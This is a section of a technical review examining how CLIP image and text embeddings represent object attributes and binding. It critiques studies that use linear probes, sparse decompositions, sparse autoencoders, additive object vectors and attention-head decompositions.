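To see how much information the lists keep, Gare and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes from up to 1,024 attribute scores. They repeated this with random strings in place of the attribute words. They also tested each probe on ImageNet-Sketch, which shows the same classes as drawings.

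| Input to the probe | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities to random strings | 65.37% | 24.26% |
| Similarities to VAW words | 69.83% | 27.65% |
| Similarities to words from all three sources | 71.05% | 30.36% |
| CLIP embedding | 73.10% | 33.04% |

The list of attribute scores loses only two points compared with the raw embedding. However, similarities to random strings, which name no property, are enough to recognise almost two-thirds of the photographs (first row), so the small loss does not show that CLIP recognises objects by attributes such as "ripe" and "metallic".

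The algebra explains why. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the text embeddings. A probe with weights u on the list s computes

u·s = 100 (Tᵀu)·v

when v has length 1. If T has 1,024 linearly independent rows, Tᵀu can equal any weight vector at all, so every linear score on the embedding is also a linear score on the list. This holds for any independent rows, whatever the strings mean. With perfect training, random strings and real words would both reach 73.10%.

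Gare and colleagues take the 5.7-point lead of real words over random strings as evidence that the words' meaning matters. The lead could also arise because random strings have very similar text embeddings. Their scores would then differ only slightly from one another, and those differences would be hard for a probe with a fixed training schedule to use. Applying the same random rotation to all the word vectors would test this, since it would keep the angles between the words but break their connection with the images.

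The VAW row is better evidence that meaning matters. Its list can have at most 634 entries, too few to preserve the whole embedding, and it still beats the random strings. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) found a similar pattern in bird classification. Random English words did as well as attributes written by GPT-3 with 512 axes, but the random words' accuracy dropped sharply with 64. Phrases that combined random colours with "wings" also did better than random words when the list was short. Word choice matters more in a short list because it has too few axes to recover the directions the task depends on by combining arbitrary words.

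The labels for these probes are kinds of object, so none of the probes identifies an attribute. Testing whether the entry for "ripe" measures ripeness requires scoring that entry alone on photographs labelled ripe and unripe.

### Do the scores follow their names?

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with parts of objects in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. They chose parts that belong to one class but not to another, such as a tail or an arch, and compared the average CLIP score for each part's name in three groups of photographs.

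| Collection | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class, without the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings (MonumAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

The score depends almost entirely on the class. Whether the part is visible changes it by less than 0.2, while switching to the other class lowers it by 1.4 to 4.4. In 40% to 50% of the comparisons within a class, the photographs without the part had the higher average, where chance would give 50%. A list with these scores would therefore describe a bird's tail whether or not the photograph showed one. Adjectives that describe a whole object may do better, because a hidden tail changes only a small area of the picture.

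Class descriptions written by language models have a related weakness. Gare and colleagues tested a set from GPT-3 that raised ImageNet accuracy from 55.31% to 59.47% when each prompt also contained the class name, but accuracy was 15.50% without the name. GPT-3 also describes a strawberry as red, but no strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch is red.

Gare and colleagues then used training photographs to choose the five best descriptions per class. Accuracy without names rose to 19.40% with the same pool and to 23.80% with the VAW and LSA words. Choosing with images therefore helps, but this doesn't show that the chosen words describe the images. The average of five similarities is still a single linear score, so five irrelevant words would also work if the average of their vectors happened to point towards the class. The random strings would have been a good control here too, but Gare and colleagues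 report them only for the linear probe.

Word scores are more convincing when averaged over whole collections, because an average over thousands of images can reveal a shift too small to help label a single image. For example, the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch scored higher on "colorless" and "gray" than ordinary ImageNet photographs did, and lower on colour words.

### Recoloured fruit

Axes for object names also respond to more than the object. Gare and colleagues noticed that CLIP tends to confuse a yellow eggplant with other yellow things, such as a lemon. To measure this effect, they combined the names of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable from a collection with each of nine colours. They searched the web for the resulting 333 phrases, such as "purple lemon", and removed irrelevant results by hand, leaving a test set of 6,050 images.

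| Prompts | Standard photographs | Colour variants |
|---|---|---|
| Class names | 81.02% | 51.25% |
| Class names with selected attributes | 85.63% | 55.09% |

Adding attributes raises scores by about four points on both sets, so the 30-point drop between them remains. Replacing colour words by hand, for example "yellow" with "purple" for a purple lemon, brought only small gains in early trials.

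Colour may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. The new images include drawings and artificially coloured fruit, and they came from a different source than the standard photographs. The 333 phrases also include each fruit's usual colour, so a fairer test would compare accuracy on purple lemons with accuracy on yellow lemons from the same web search. This would remove most of the difference in style.

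The mistake with the yellow eggplant fits the idea that the axes overlap. If the text vector for "lemon" has a large component along "yellow", any yellow object scores higher as a lemon. The image embedding evidently contains the colour, but the class vectors give it too much weight. The test doesn't show whether the overlap also raises the "yellow" score of objects that are usually yellow. Scoring grey drawings of lemons and bananas against "yellow" would measure that effect.

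### A subspace for adjectives

Instead of giving each word its own axis, Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2023), in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, looked for a set of directions shared by adjectives in general. They embedded 18,021 adjectives, 112,219 nouns, 7,295 verbs and 3,910 adverbs from WordNet, a dictionary database, with CLIP's text encoder. The adjective subspace consists of the k perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix W, that maximise

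(1 − λ) |WᵀX_A|² − λ Σ_j |WᵀX_j|²

Here X_A holds the adjective embeddings, the X_j hold those of the other three classes, and |·|² adds up the squared entries. Oldfield and colleagues set λ to ½ and can divide each term by its number of words, so that nouns do not dominate. The solution is the k leading eigenvectors of the matrix

C = (1 − λ) X_A X_Aᵀ − λ Σ_j X_j X_jᵀ

Suppose adjectives have an average squared coordinate of 0.5 along one direction and 0.3 along another, while nouns have 0.6 and 0.05 along the same two directions. Ordinary principal component analysis of the adjectives would pick the first direction, where they vary most. With nouns as the only other class, the formula gives the first direction −0.05 and the second 0.125, so it picks the second.

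Before this calculation, they map the embeddings onto a flat space, as Berasi and colleagues do. Projecting an image onto the subspace then keeps only WWᵀz, and subtracting WWᵀz leaves the rest. In the first two-dimensional example, with a wet dog at (5, 1), an ideal adjective subspace would be the vertical axis. Projection would place both the wet dog and a wet road at (0, 1), so even matching to the nearest example would identify wetness. Subtracting the projection would leave the dog at (5, 0), with no indication of wet or dry.

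The actual subspace depends on the words used to build it. Oldfield and colleagues dropped every word that belongs to more than one part of speech, including "wet" and "dry", which are also verbs. The subspace therefore covers wetness only to the extent that words such as "soggy" supply the same direction.

Oldfield and colleagues' tests mostly concern text and objects. In the learned subspaces, the embeddings of words in the intended class kept much more of their length than those of words in the other classes. With an image generator that takes CLIP embeddings as input, removing the adjective component from an artist's name produced pictures of a person, while removing the noun component produced artwork in the artist's style. The pictures illustrate well what the subspaces contain, though Oldfield and colleagues note that the separation fails for some prompts.

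Projecting photographs onto the noun subspace before matching them to class names raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 on 14 of 15 collections, from 56.5% to 57.8% on ImageNet and from 82.2% to 87.7% on the shoes of UT-Zappos. Accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.0% on flowers. However, the noun subspace had 500 of the 512 dimensions, so the projection removed only 12 directions. One of the largest gains, from 37.8% to 44.7%, came on FER2013, a collection of facial expressions. An expression is a state of a face, so a projection that isolated objects from their appearance should have made it harder to recognise.

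These results support the claim that some directions interfere with text matching, but they do not show that the adjective subspace makes attributes easier to identify in photographs. Repeating image matching on MIT-States after projecting the embeddings onto that subspace would test this directly.

### Sparse decompositions into words

Sparse decomposition handles overlap by making the words compete. SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, represents an image embedding z as a sum of a few word vectors with weights that cannot be negative. It finds the weights by minimising

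|Cw − z|² + 2λ Σ_j w_j

where the columns of C are the word vectors and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The vocabulary holds the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in LAION captions, after the removal of near-duplicates. Because of the modality gap, SpLiCE first subtracts the average image from the images and the average word from the words. Most images then need between 5 and 20 words.

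For the image on the "ripe" vector, a penalty of λ = 0.25 gives "ripe" a weight of 0.75. "Red" gets a weight of zero, despite its similarity of 0.8 to the image, because "ripe" already accounts for that similarity. A word's weight therefore depends on the other words available, so this readout, unlike the others, is not linear.

Competition between words creates a new problem, because a sparse decomposition, like a caption, tends to leave out attributes that the noun implies. If "yellow" is at (1, 0), "fruit" at (0, 1) and "lemon" halfway between them at (0.71, 0.71), an image at the "lemon" point needs a total weight of 1 with "lemon" alone, but 1.42 with "yellow" and "fruit". The penalty therefore favours "lemon", and "yellow" gets a weight of zero although the lemon is yellow. Bhalla and colleagues use the same example to suggest why nouns dominate the decompositions on every collection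 they examined, while adjectives are rarer and have smaller weights.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the words with random vectors. The random vectors often reconstructed the embeddings about as closely as words did, measured by cosine similarity, but reconstructions from words were matched to class names much more accurately. The researchers conclude that words capture the meaningful part of the embedding. However, the comparison favours words because the class prompts are also text embeddings and many class names are in the vocabulary. Adding ImageNet's missing labels to the vocabulary raised accuracy further.

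Two other experiments tested individual words. In photographs of cars, the average weight of "yellow" for each model year roughly followed the true share of yellow cars. In CelebA, setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered a probe's accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 59%, while its accuracy on gender fell from 89% to 85%. Most of the information the probe used to detect glasses evidently came from these weights, but glasses are an object, so they suit a vocabulary of nouns.

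### Sparse autoencoders compared with probes

A sparse autoencoder learns its own axes instead of taking them from a vocabulary. This small network converts an embedding into a longer list of features, most of them zero, then reconstructs the embedding as a weighted sum of one vector per active feature. People name the features afterwards by looking at the images that activate them. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows a feature that responds to blond hair, whereas CLIP's original features responded to a mixture of things.

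High accuracy with a list of named sparse autoencoder features is weak evidence that the names are correct, as it is with a list of attribute words. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), a linear probe recognised 100 kinds of object with 84.87% accuracy from the sparse autoencoder features and 86.93% from the CLIP embedding.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features, on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of bird photographs. They used labels for 312 attributes to find the best feature for each attribute. A second method allowed up to three features per attribute and counted the attribute as present if any of them was active. They scored the matches by F1 and subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder.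 This baseline score rises with the number of features because more features produce more accidental matches.

Groups of features did better than single ones, but every type of autoencoder did much worse than linear probes trained on the same embeddings. So the embeddings contain attribute information that no small group of features isolates. Part of the gap arises because a probe can weight every entry of the embedding, while the matching uses only whether a feature is on or off. Rare attributes were matched especially poorly. For example, none of the four photographs that most strongly activated the match for purple underparts showed purple underparts.

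Klotz and colleagues also used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird at a time, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and kept 2,933 pairs of images. A feature that encodes the attribute should switch on or off with the edit. For one type of autoencoder, adding features improved the match with the labels but made the response to edits much worse, so some of the better matches relied on properties that accompany the attribute. Features matched to attributes that the edit left alone changed in about 21% of cases. Klotz and colleagues consider this rate low, but it means that editing one attribute can alter the apparent values of others.

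Common measures of interpretability would miss such faults. One, monosemanticity, gave nearly the same score to trained and untrained autoencoders. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders for three other image encoders. They found that the standard measures did not agree with each other or with a test of whether a language model could predict a feature's activity from its description. Sparse features with nearly perpendicular vectors can still be hard to name.

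In the bird experiment, the four photographs with the strongest response for a cone-shaped bill all had the matching label, and so did the top four for brown upperparts. Three of the top four for orange upperparts showed orange plumage, but on the underside of the bird.

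## Which object has which colour: scenes with two objects

An autoencoder feature that responds to orange plumage on the wrong part of a bird detects the colour but not what it belongs to. The same problem arises in whole scenes. A photograph of a wet dog on a dry road involves the same four concepts as one of a dry dog on a wet road, so an embedding that only listed the concepts would be the same for both. Representing which attribute belongs to which object is called binding. CLIP's text matching does little better than guessing on tests of binding, yet linear probes can read the colour of a particular object from the same image embeddings almost perfectly.

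### A bag of concepts

The claim that CLIP treats a scene as an unordered bag of concepts is based largely on tests with swapped captions. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) paired photographs of two objects with a correct caption and one that swapped the objects' attributes, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Over 28,748 cases, CLIP scored the correct caption higher 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. BLIP, another model trained on images and captions, reached 88%.

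They also shuffled the words in ordinary captions and found that most models were still nearly as good at matching captions to photographs. CLIP is trained on such matching, so its training does little to teach the encoders binding.

In a perfect bag of concepts, the caption "red cube and blue sphere" would have the embedding

t = u_red + u_cube + u_blue + u_sphere

The caption "blue cube and red sphere" has the same sum, so its cosine similarity to any image would be the same too.

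*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, first posted in 2022, tested CLIP on the same five-label task that Newman and colleagues used for scenes of two solids. For a red cube and a yellow sphere, two of the four wrong labels swap the colours ("red sphere" and "yellow cube"), and the other two are random. CLIP chose the right label for 31% of the images in one set of 20,000 and 7% in another. A model that recognised the colours and shapes but not which went together would score about 33%, because it could rule out the random labels but would have to guess among the other three.

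Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, argue that this test is unfair because each label describes only one object. "Yellow cube" combines the colour of one object with the shape of the other, so it may match the whole scene better than "red cube" does, which would explain a score as low as 7%. They therefore used captions that describe both objects.

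### One probe for each kind of object

CLIP may fail to match an image to its caption for either of two reasons. The image embedding may lack information about which object has which colour, or the image and text embeddings may both contain it but in directions that do not correspond. To distinguish these causes, Koishigarina and colleagues compared text matching with probes that use only image embeddings.

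For each shape in the CLEVR scenes, a linear classifier was trained to predict its colour. The cube classifier, for example, uses only images that contain a cube and chooses among eight colours. The test was repeated on PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, two collections of realistic computer-generated images of animals. All the results are for CLIP ViT-L/14.

| Collection | Right caption preferred to swapped one | Colour probe on image embeddings | Chance for the probe |
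|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The PUG:SPAR score is the least informative, because the animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured. A probe could predict the answer from the animal's position. Koishigarina and colleagues created PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut.

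The CLEVR test holds out combinations of two objects. Three shapes and eight colours give 192 combinations, shown in 5,000 images, or about 26 images each. The test set contains 19 combinations that never occur in training. For example, it might show a brown cube with a red cylinder, while the training images show brown cubes only with other objects. The probe therefore cannot succeed by memorising whole scenes. The training images still include brown cubes, because a classifier can't learn to predict "brown" for cubes without examples of brown cubes.

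### How much a bag of concepts would give away

Comparing the probe's accuracy of 0.96 with the chance level of 0.12 overstates its success. A bag of concepts would still reveal which two colours are present. Guessing between them would be right half the time when the colours differ and always when they match, as they do in one CLEVR scene out of eight, so it would be right 56% of the time overall. The probe's accuracy is also well above this level.

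Koishigarina and colleagues also reset CLIP's image encoder to random weights and, as a control, trained it to identify the colours in a scene but not which object had each colour. A colour probe on its embeddings scored 0.66. The same procedure with the text encoder gave 0.85, so an encoder can retain a good deal of binding that its training did not require. The control is therefore not a pure bag of concepts, which makes CLIP's lead over it more impressive.

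A linear probe can succeed even if the encoder has learned nothing about the property. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden coordinates through random cosine functions and then through a network with random weights. Linear regression recovered both coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

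Random weights also preserve some binding in images. A follow-up study, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), tested linear probes on PUG:SPARE. A probe succeeded on a scene if it ranked both of the animal-colour combinations present above every absent one. With an untrained image encoder, the probes succeeded on 71% of scenes. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the paper gives both 88% and 96%. CLIP's training evidently helps the probes, but part of their success comes from having hundreds of varied features to combine.

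### Crowded scenes

When Koishigarina and colleagues increased the number of objects in the CLEVR scenes from two to ten, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6, while the accuracy of the text probes stayed above 0.8. Part of the decline comes from the scoring. If a scene has several cubes, an answer counts as correct only if it gives all their colours. Ten objects of three shapes include about 3.3 of each shape on average, so a probe that read each colour correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 0.9^3.3, or 0.7.

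They also trained classifiers to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Accuracy stayed above 0.80 with up to 35 objects, while text matching and an untrained encoder remained at chance. They take this as further evidence of binding, but a bag of concepts that included counts could also solve the task. The number of red objects equals the number of cubes unless the red sphere is present, which makes it one higher, and a linear readout can compute that difference. The two-object test is stronger evidence because both arrangements contain one of each concept, so counting does not help.

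Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, argue that linear probes are too limited for binding. They measure the share of the uncertainty about which objects are present that an embedding removes for someone who already knows which colours and shapes occur:

share = 1 − H(O | Z, F) / H(O | F)

Here O is the set of objects, F the set of features, Z the embedding and H the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a scene contains a cube and a sphere, one red and one blue, two arrangements are possible, and H(O | F) is one bit when both are equally likely. A probe that always gave the true arrangement a probability of 0.9 would leave 0.15 bits of uncertainty, so the share removed would be 85%.

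In scenes of 18 coloured shapes, a linear probe on DINOv2's summary vector recovered only 0.8% of the information about which shape had which colour. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of entries in the vector, recovered 37.9%. This experiment did not use CLIP, but it shows that a low linear score in a crowded scene is weak evidence that the embedding lacks this information.

### A linear map for the text embeddings

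If CLIP's image and text embeddings both contain the binding but in different directions, a correction to one of them should make text matching work. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied every text embedding t by the same matrix A, which changes the score from x·t to

x·(At) = (Aᵀx)·t

where x is the image embedding. In the general readout formula, the weight vector w is now At instead of t. The matrix has 768 × 768 entries and starts as the identity, which leaves the text embeddings unchanged. Training then raises the scores of correct captions and lowers those of wrong ones, including captions with swapped colours. CLIP's own weights stay fixed.

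Accuracy in choosing between the two captions rose from 0.58 to 0.95 on the CLEVR test scenes (the earlier figure of 0.56 was not for this test set) and from 0.50 to 0.94 on PUG:SPARE. Applying a matrix to the image embeddings instead gave similar results, as expected from the equation. Since the same matrix was used for every caption, this is good evidence that the two encoders represent these scenes in related ways.

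The probe weights support the same conclusion. Koishigarina and colleagues trained colour probes on the image embeddings and on the text embeddings, then compared their weights. On CLEVR, the cosine similarity was 0.20 before the correction and 0.75 after it. Before the correction, the direction that encoded "the cube is red" was therefore quite different in images and text. Some increase was expected, because training A rewards agreement between images and captions.

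### Smaller gains on photographs

For real photographs, Koishigarina and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/32 and trained the matrix on either the COCO or the CC3M caption collection. They compared the result with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP whose encoders Yuksekgonul and colleagues had trained further with shuffled captions.

| Test | CLIP | Matrix trained on COCO | Matrix trained on CC3M | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
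| Swapped attributes (ARO) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Swapped relations (ARO) | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Swapped words (SugarCrepe) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Naming objects (ImageNet) | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The attribute test in ARO, the benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, is the closest to the CLEVR task but shows the smallest gain, five or six points. Even retraining the encoders adds only eight points. The photographs may be harder, or their image embeddings may contain less information about which attribute belongs to which object. A linear probe for each kind of object could help decide between these explanations, but it would need many photographs of the same objects with different attributes.

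Some of the gains may come from the captions alone. The wrong captions used in training are often nonsense, such as "a red moped on a helmet man", so the matrix could learn to give odd captions a low score whatever the image shows, much as some prompts score higher on every photograph in ordinary text matching. This bias would help on ARO, where many swapped captions are odd, but less on SugarCrepe, whose wrong captions make sense. It cannot explain the success on CLEVR, where a blue cube is as normal as a red one. Scoring each caption against only the average image embedding would measure the effect.

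The correction also makes text matching five to ten points worse at naming objects on ImageNet. Probes on the image embeddings score the same as before because those embeddings do not change.

### Scenes as sums of object vectors

The follow-up study explains how one embedding can hold two objects and still keep their colours apart. Uselis and colleagues found that the embedding of a two-object scene is close to the sum of two vectors, one for each object:

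z ≈ u_red cube + u_blue sphere

Averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain a red cube gives an estimate of the vector for a red cube. On CLEVR, sums of such vectors explained 78% of the variation in the image embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/32, or 83% with separate averages for each position.

This structure preserves binding only if the object vectors are not themselves exact sums of a colour vector and a shape vector. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for red and −1 for blue, the second is 1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere, and the third is 0.2 times the product of the first two:

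- red cube (1, 1, 0.2)
- blue sphere (−1, −1, 0.2)
- blue cube (−1, 1, −0.2)
- red sphere (1, −1, −0.2)

The vectors for a red cube and a blue sphere sum to (0, 0, 0.4), while those for a blue cube and a red sphere sum to (0, 0, −0.4). A probe with w = (0, 0, 1) distinguishes the two scenes. Without the third coordinate, both sums would be (0, 0). Exact linear factorization makes an attribute easy to read when there is only one object, but summing the vectors of two objects would then lose the information about which object has which colour.

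CLIP's embeddings contain something beyond colour and shape. On PUG:SPARE, sums of separate colour and animal vectors explained 71% of the variation in the image embeddings, while sums of object vectors explained 84%. Both figures use separate averages for each position. Without separate averages, the figures were 30% and 75%, so the size of the difference depends heavily on how the vectors are estimated.

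Uselis and colleagues then subtracted the colour and animal vectors from each embedding and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for separate colours and animals, but only from 96% to 85% for combinations such as "red lion". Subtracting the object vectors reduced accuracy for combinations to 1%. The information about which animal has which colour therefore lies mainly in the part of the object vectors that the colour and animal vectors don't capture.

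Text vectors for single objects do not combine as well into a query for images. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026), averaging the text embeddings of a scene's objects lowered Recall@10 (how often the right image is among the top ten results) from 0.230 to 0.094. This drop would be expected if the two encoders build their object vectors differently.

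### Replacing one object with another

If scenes are sums, subtracting one object's vector and adding another's should give the embedding of the altered scene. To turn a red cube into a green one, Uselis and colleagues computed

z_new = z − u_red cube + u_green cube

They then checked whether the nearest real embedding belonged to a scene with the intended objects.

| Encoder and input | Objects share no colour or shape | Objects share one |
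|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, CLEVR images | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, CLEVR images | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, captions | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The edits work almost perfectly when the two objects have nothing in common. Even vectors taken from images of single objects gave 0.97 with ViT-B/32. But the method mostly fails when the objects share an attribute, such as both being red, possibly because two red objects do not make an embedding twice as "red" as one does, so subtracting a whole red-cube vector removes too much. Smaller edits often worked better in these scenes, which fits that explanation.

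### Pairs that training left out

In the three-coordinate example, multiplication gives the third coordinate for any colour and shape, so a model that had learned this rule could give a red cube the right coordinates even if its training images had included none. CLIP does not appear to follow such a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes containing only colour-shape pairs that were absent from training. Probes applied to the predicted image embeddings identified individual colours and shapes with up to 97% accuracy, but objects with at most 20%. A formula based on multiplication recovered almost none of the objects.

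This limits what we can conclude from the colour probe's result of 0.96. CLIP gives familiar objects such as red cubes and blue cubes distinguishable vectors, so a probe can learn to recognise each of them from examples, but those examples don't show where the vector for a brown cube lies.

The linear map has the same limitation. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* uses a stricter split than Koishigarina and colleagues do, with some colour–shape pairs missing from training. On that split, their map scored 1.29%, and a CLIP model with fine-tuned encoders scored 0.25%. After they reshuffled the same scenes so that every pair appeared in training, the map scored 94.3%.

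Scores this far below the 20% chance level suggest that the models learned to reject unfamiliar pairs. In training, "red cube" is a natural wrong answer for a scene with a grey cube and a red sphere, but it is never a right answer. The strict split therefore probably makes the map seem worse at generalising than it is. However, the networks that learned to predict embeddings without any wrong answers also failed on new pairs.

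Models of this type can bind new pairs. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes written as lists of symbols. With 400 possible objects, the encoders had to be trained on about half of them before they reliably recognised the rest, while with 2,500 or more, about 30% to 40% was enough. The encoders that generalised best also fitted the multiplication formula best. These results count against the idea that recognising concepts and binding them fundamentally conflict, an idea Uselis and colleagues associate with *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025).

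Uselis and colleagues suggest that an irregular rule also explains why CLIP's captions and images fail to match. Two encoders would agree on new objects if they had learned the same simple rule, but might not if they had learned each object separately. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing CLIP's training. The comparison with the new encoders is also uneven, because CLEVR has only 24 colour–shape pairs to infer a rule from.

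### From coloured solids to wetness and age

Colour is unusually easy to study in CLEVR. Each object has one plain colour, every colour occurs with every shape, and red looks the same on a cube as on a sphere. The appearance of wetness and age varies more from one kind of object to another, so a rule for combining them with objects could be even less regular than the rule for colour.

Uselis and colleagues ran a small test on more varied images, using 625 pictures from an image generator. Each showed two household objects with patterned surfaces, such as a striped mug next to a floral vase. Sums of object vectors identified the right picture out of all 625 in 54% of cases. This rose to 81%, where chance is 25%, when the only alternatives were one picture with the patterns or objects recombined and two random ones. The additive structure therefore extends beyond plain solids, though less accurately.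 However, a printed pattern is still closer to a colour than to a state such as wet or melted.

Using CLIP ViT-L/14, Huang and colleagues trained probes that recovered 68.1% of the binding information in CLEVR scenes. In real photographs, the probes recovered 45.8% for colours and 39.9% for a set of common attributes. With a higher-resolution version of the model, they recovered 46.4% for colours and 45.6% for common attributes, so binding is not clearly worse for the broader set. The probes read a longer vector than the usual image embedding, because it also included the average of the image patch vectors. The percentages for photographs depend on the assumption that objects occur independently of one another.

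Binding matters less when a photograph shows one main object, as most pictures in MIT-States do. It also was not the main cause of CLIP's errors on object states in instructional videos, since cropping the frames to the object barely changed the score. Something other than binding must explain low scores for wetness in those settings.

Uselis and colleagues know of no collection of real photographs with every combination that a controlled test requires. Joining existing photographs would be an easy substitute. One set of images could show a wet dog beside a dry road, and another a dry dog beside a wet road, with the dog placed on the left or right at random. A linear probe would be trained to classify whether the dog was wet, then tested on photographs of dogs and roads that were absent from training. The same design would work for age, with a young man beside an old woman and the reverse.

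## Where in the image encoder attributes can be read

The place where an attribute can be read may be a direction in the final embedding, a layer or smaller component of the network, or a patch of the image. Nearly all the experiments so far used only the final embedding, so they concern directions. For example, if a linear probe on that embedding could tell whether a dog was wet, the embedding would contain a direction for wetness, but the result would not show where else in the encoder wetness can be read.

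### The embedding as a sum over attention heads

CLIP's Vision Transformer keeps one vector for each image patch and one extra vector, the class token, which becomes the image embedding. Each layer adds to these vectors in two steps. First, several attention heads (16 in ViT-L/14) each collect a weighted mixture of information from all the vectors. Then a small network called an MLP processes each vector separately. Because the layers only add, the final class token is its starting value plus everything the layers added to it.

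Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to write the image embedding as

z = z₀ + Σ c(l, h) + Σ m(l)

where z₀ comes from the starting value, c(l, h) from head h in layer l, and m(l) from the MLP in layer l. All the terms are in the space that images share with text. A linear score splits in the same way, since w·z is the sum of w's dot products with the separate terms. For a wetness probe trained on the final embedding, this would give each head's share of the score.

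Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing some of them with their averages over many images, a technique called mean ablation. In an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 model, replacing every MLP term lowered text-matching accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the attention terms of all but the last four layers also made little difference, so most of the direct influence on the embedding comes from the 64 heads in those four layers.

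This method measures only direct influence. If an early layer detects a colour and a late head passes it on, the method attributes the effect entirely to the late head. ImageNet accuracy also depends on naming objects, so removing a term that carried only wetness might not lower it.

### Describing what a head contributes

Gandelsman and colleagues' method for describing a head, TextSpan, chooses from 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT:

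1. Compute the head's contribution for many images.
2. Take the dot product of each sentence's text embedding with these contributions, and pick the sentence whose dot products vary most.
3. Remove that sentence's direction from the contributions and from the other sentences.
4. Repeat until the list is long enough.

Suppose a head's contributions to four images are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the candidates are "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.8, 0.6) and "striped" at (0, 1). The candidates' dot products with the contributions have variances of 4, 2.92 and 1, so TextSpan picks "red" first. It then removes the "red" direction to keep near-synonyms from filling the list. This leaves "crimson" at (0, 0.6) with a variance of 0.36, while "striped" still has a variance of 1, so TextSpan picks "striped" second.

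With 60 sentences per head and everything else replaced by averages, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, close to the original 75.25%. Lists of common words or random directions did worse at every length. Many heads had top sentences on a single theme:

| Head | Theme | Some of its top sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
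| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Layer 23, head 12 | Texture | "Artwork with woven basket design", "Image with houndstooth patterns" |

The themes match the attribute families in this report only loosely. Several of the colour sentences describe the tone of the whole photograph, and the texture sentences describe patterns rather than a shiny or rough finish. None of the nine heads that Gandelsman and colleagues use as their main examples concerns wetness, age or size.

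The choice of sentences may also make the heads look more specialised than they are. After finding the first patterns, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more sentences of the same kinds, such as sentences about colours. A head that responded partly to colour could then match many more colour sentences.

### How well the roles hold up

The evidence for the colour, shape and texture heads consists of example image searches. Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved the images whose contribution from a given head best matched that head's top sentence, and the images fitted the sentence. They also used single heads to find images similar to a given photograph, and for one photograph the colour head returned black-and-white objects.

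They tested location heads more strictly using Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP often confuses waterbirds with landbirds when the background is unusual. Replacing the contributions of the location heads with their averages raised accuracy in the worst group from 47.7% to 72.9%. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials, and the best trial reached 57.7%. The location heads therefore had a specific effect, but the experiment did not test the colour, shape or texture heads specifically. A similar test could remove the colour head and check whether CLIP gets worse at recognising colours but not shapes.

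Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, later studied CLIP and five other image encoders and found that roles are less neatly divided. Often one component carried several features, or one feature was spread over several components, so they scored each component for each feature instead of assigning it a single role. To score a component for "pattern", they projected its contributions and the whole embeddings onto the directions of phrases such as "striped pattern", then measured how closely the two sets of projections agreed across images.

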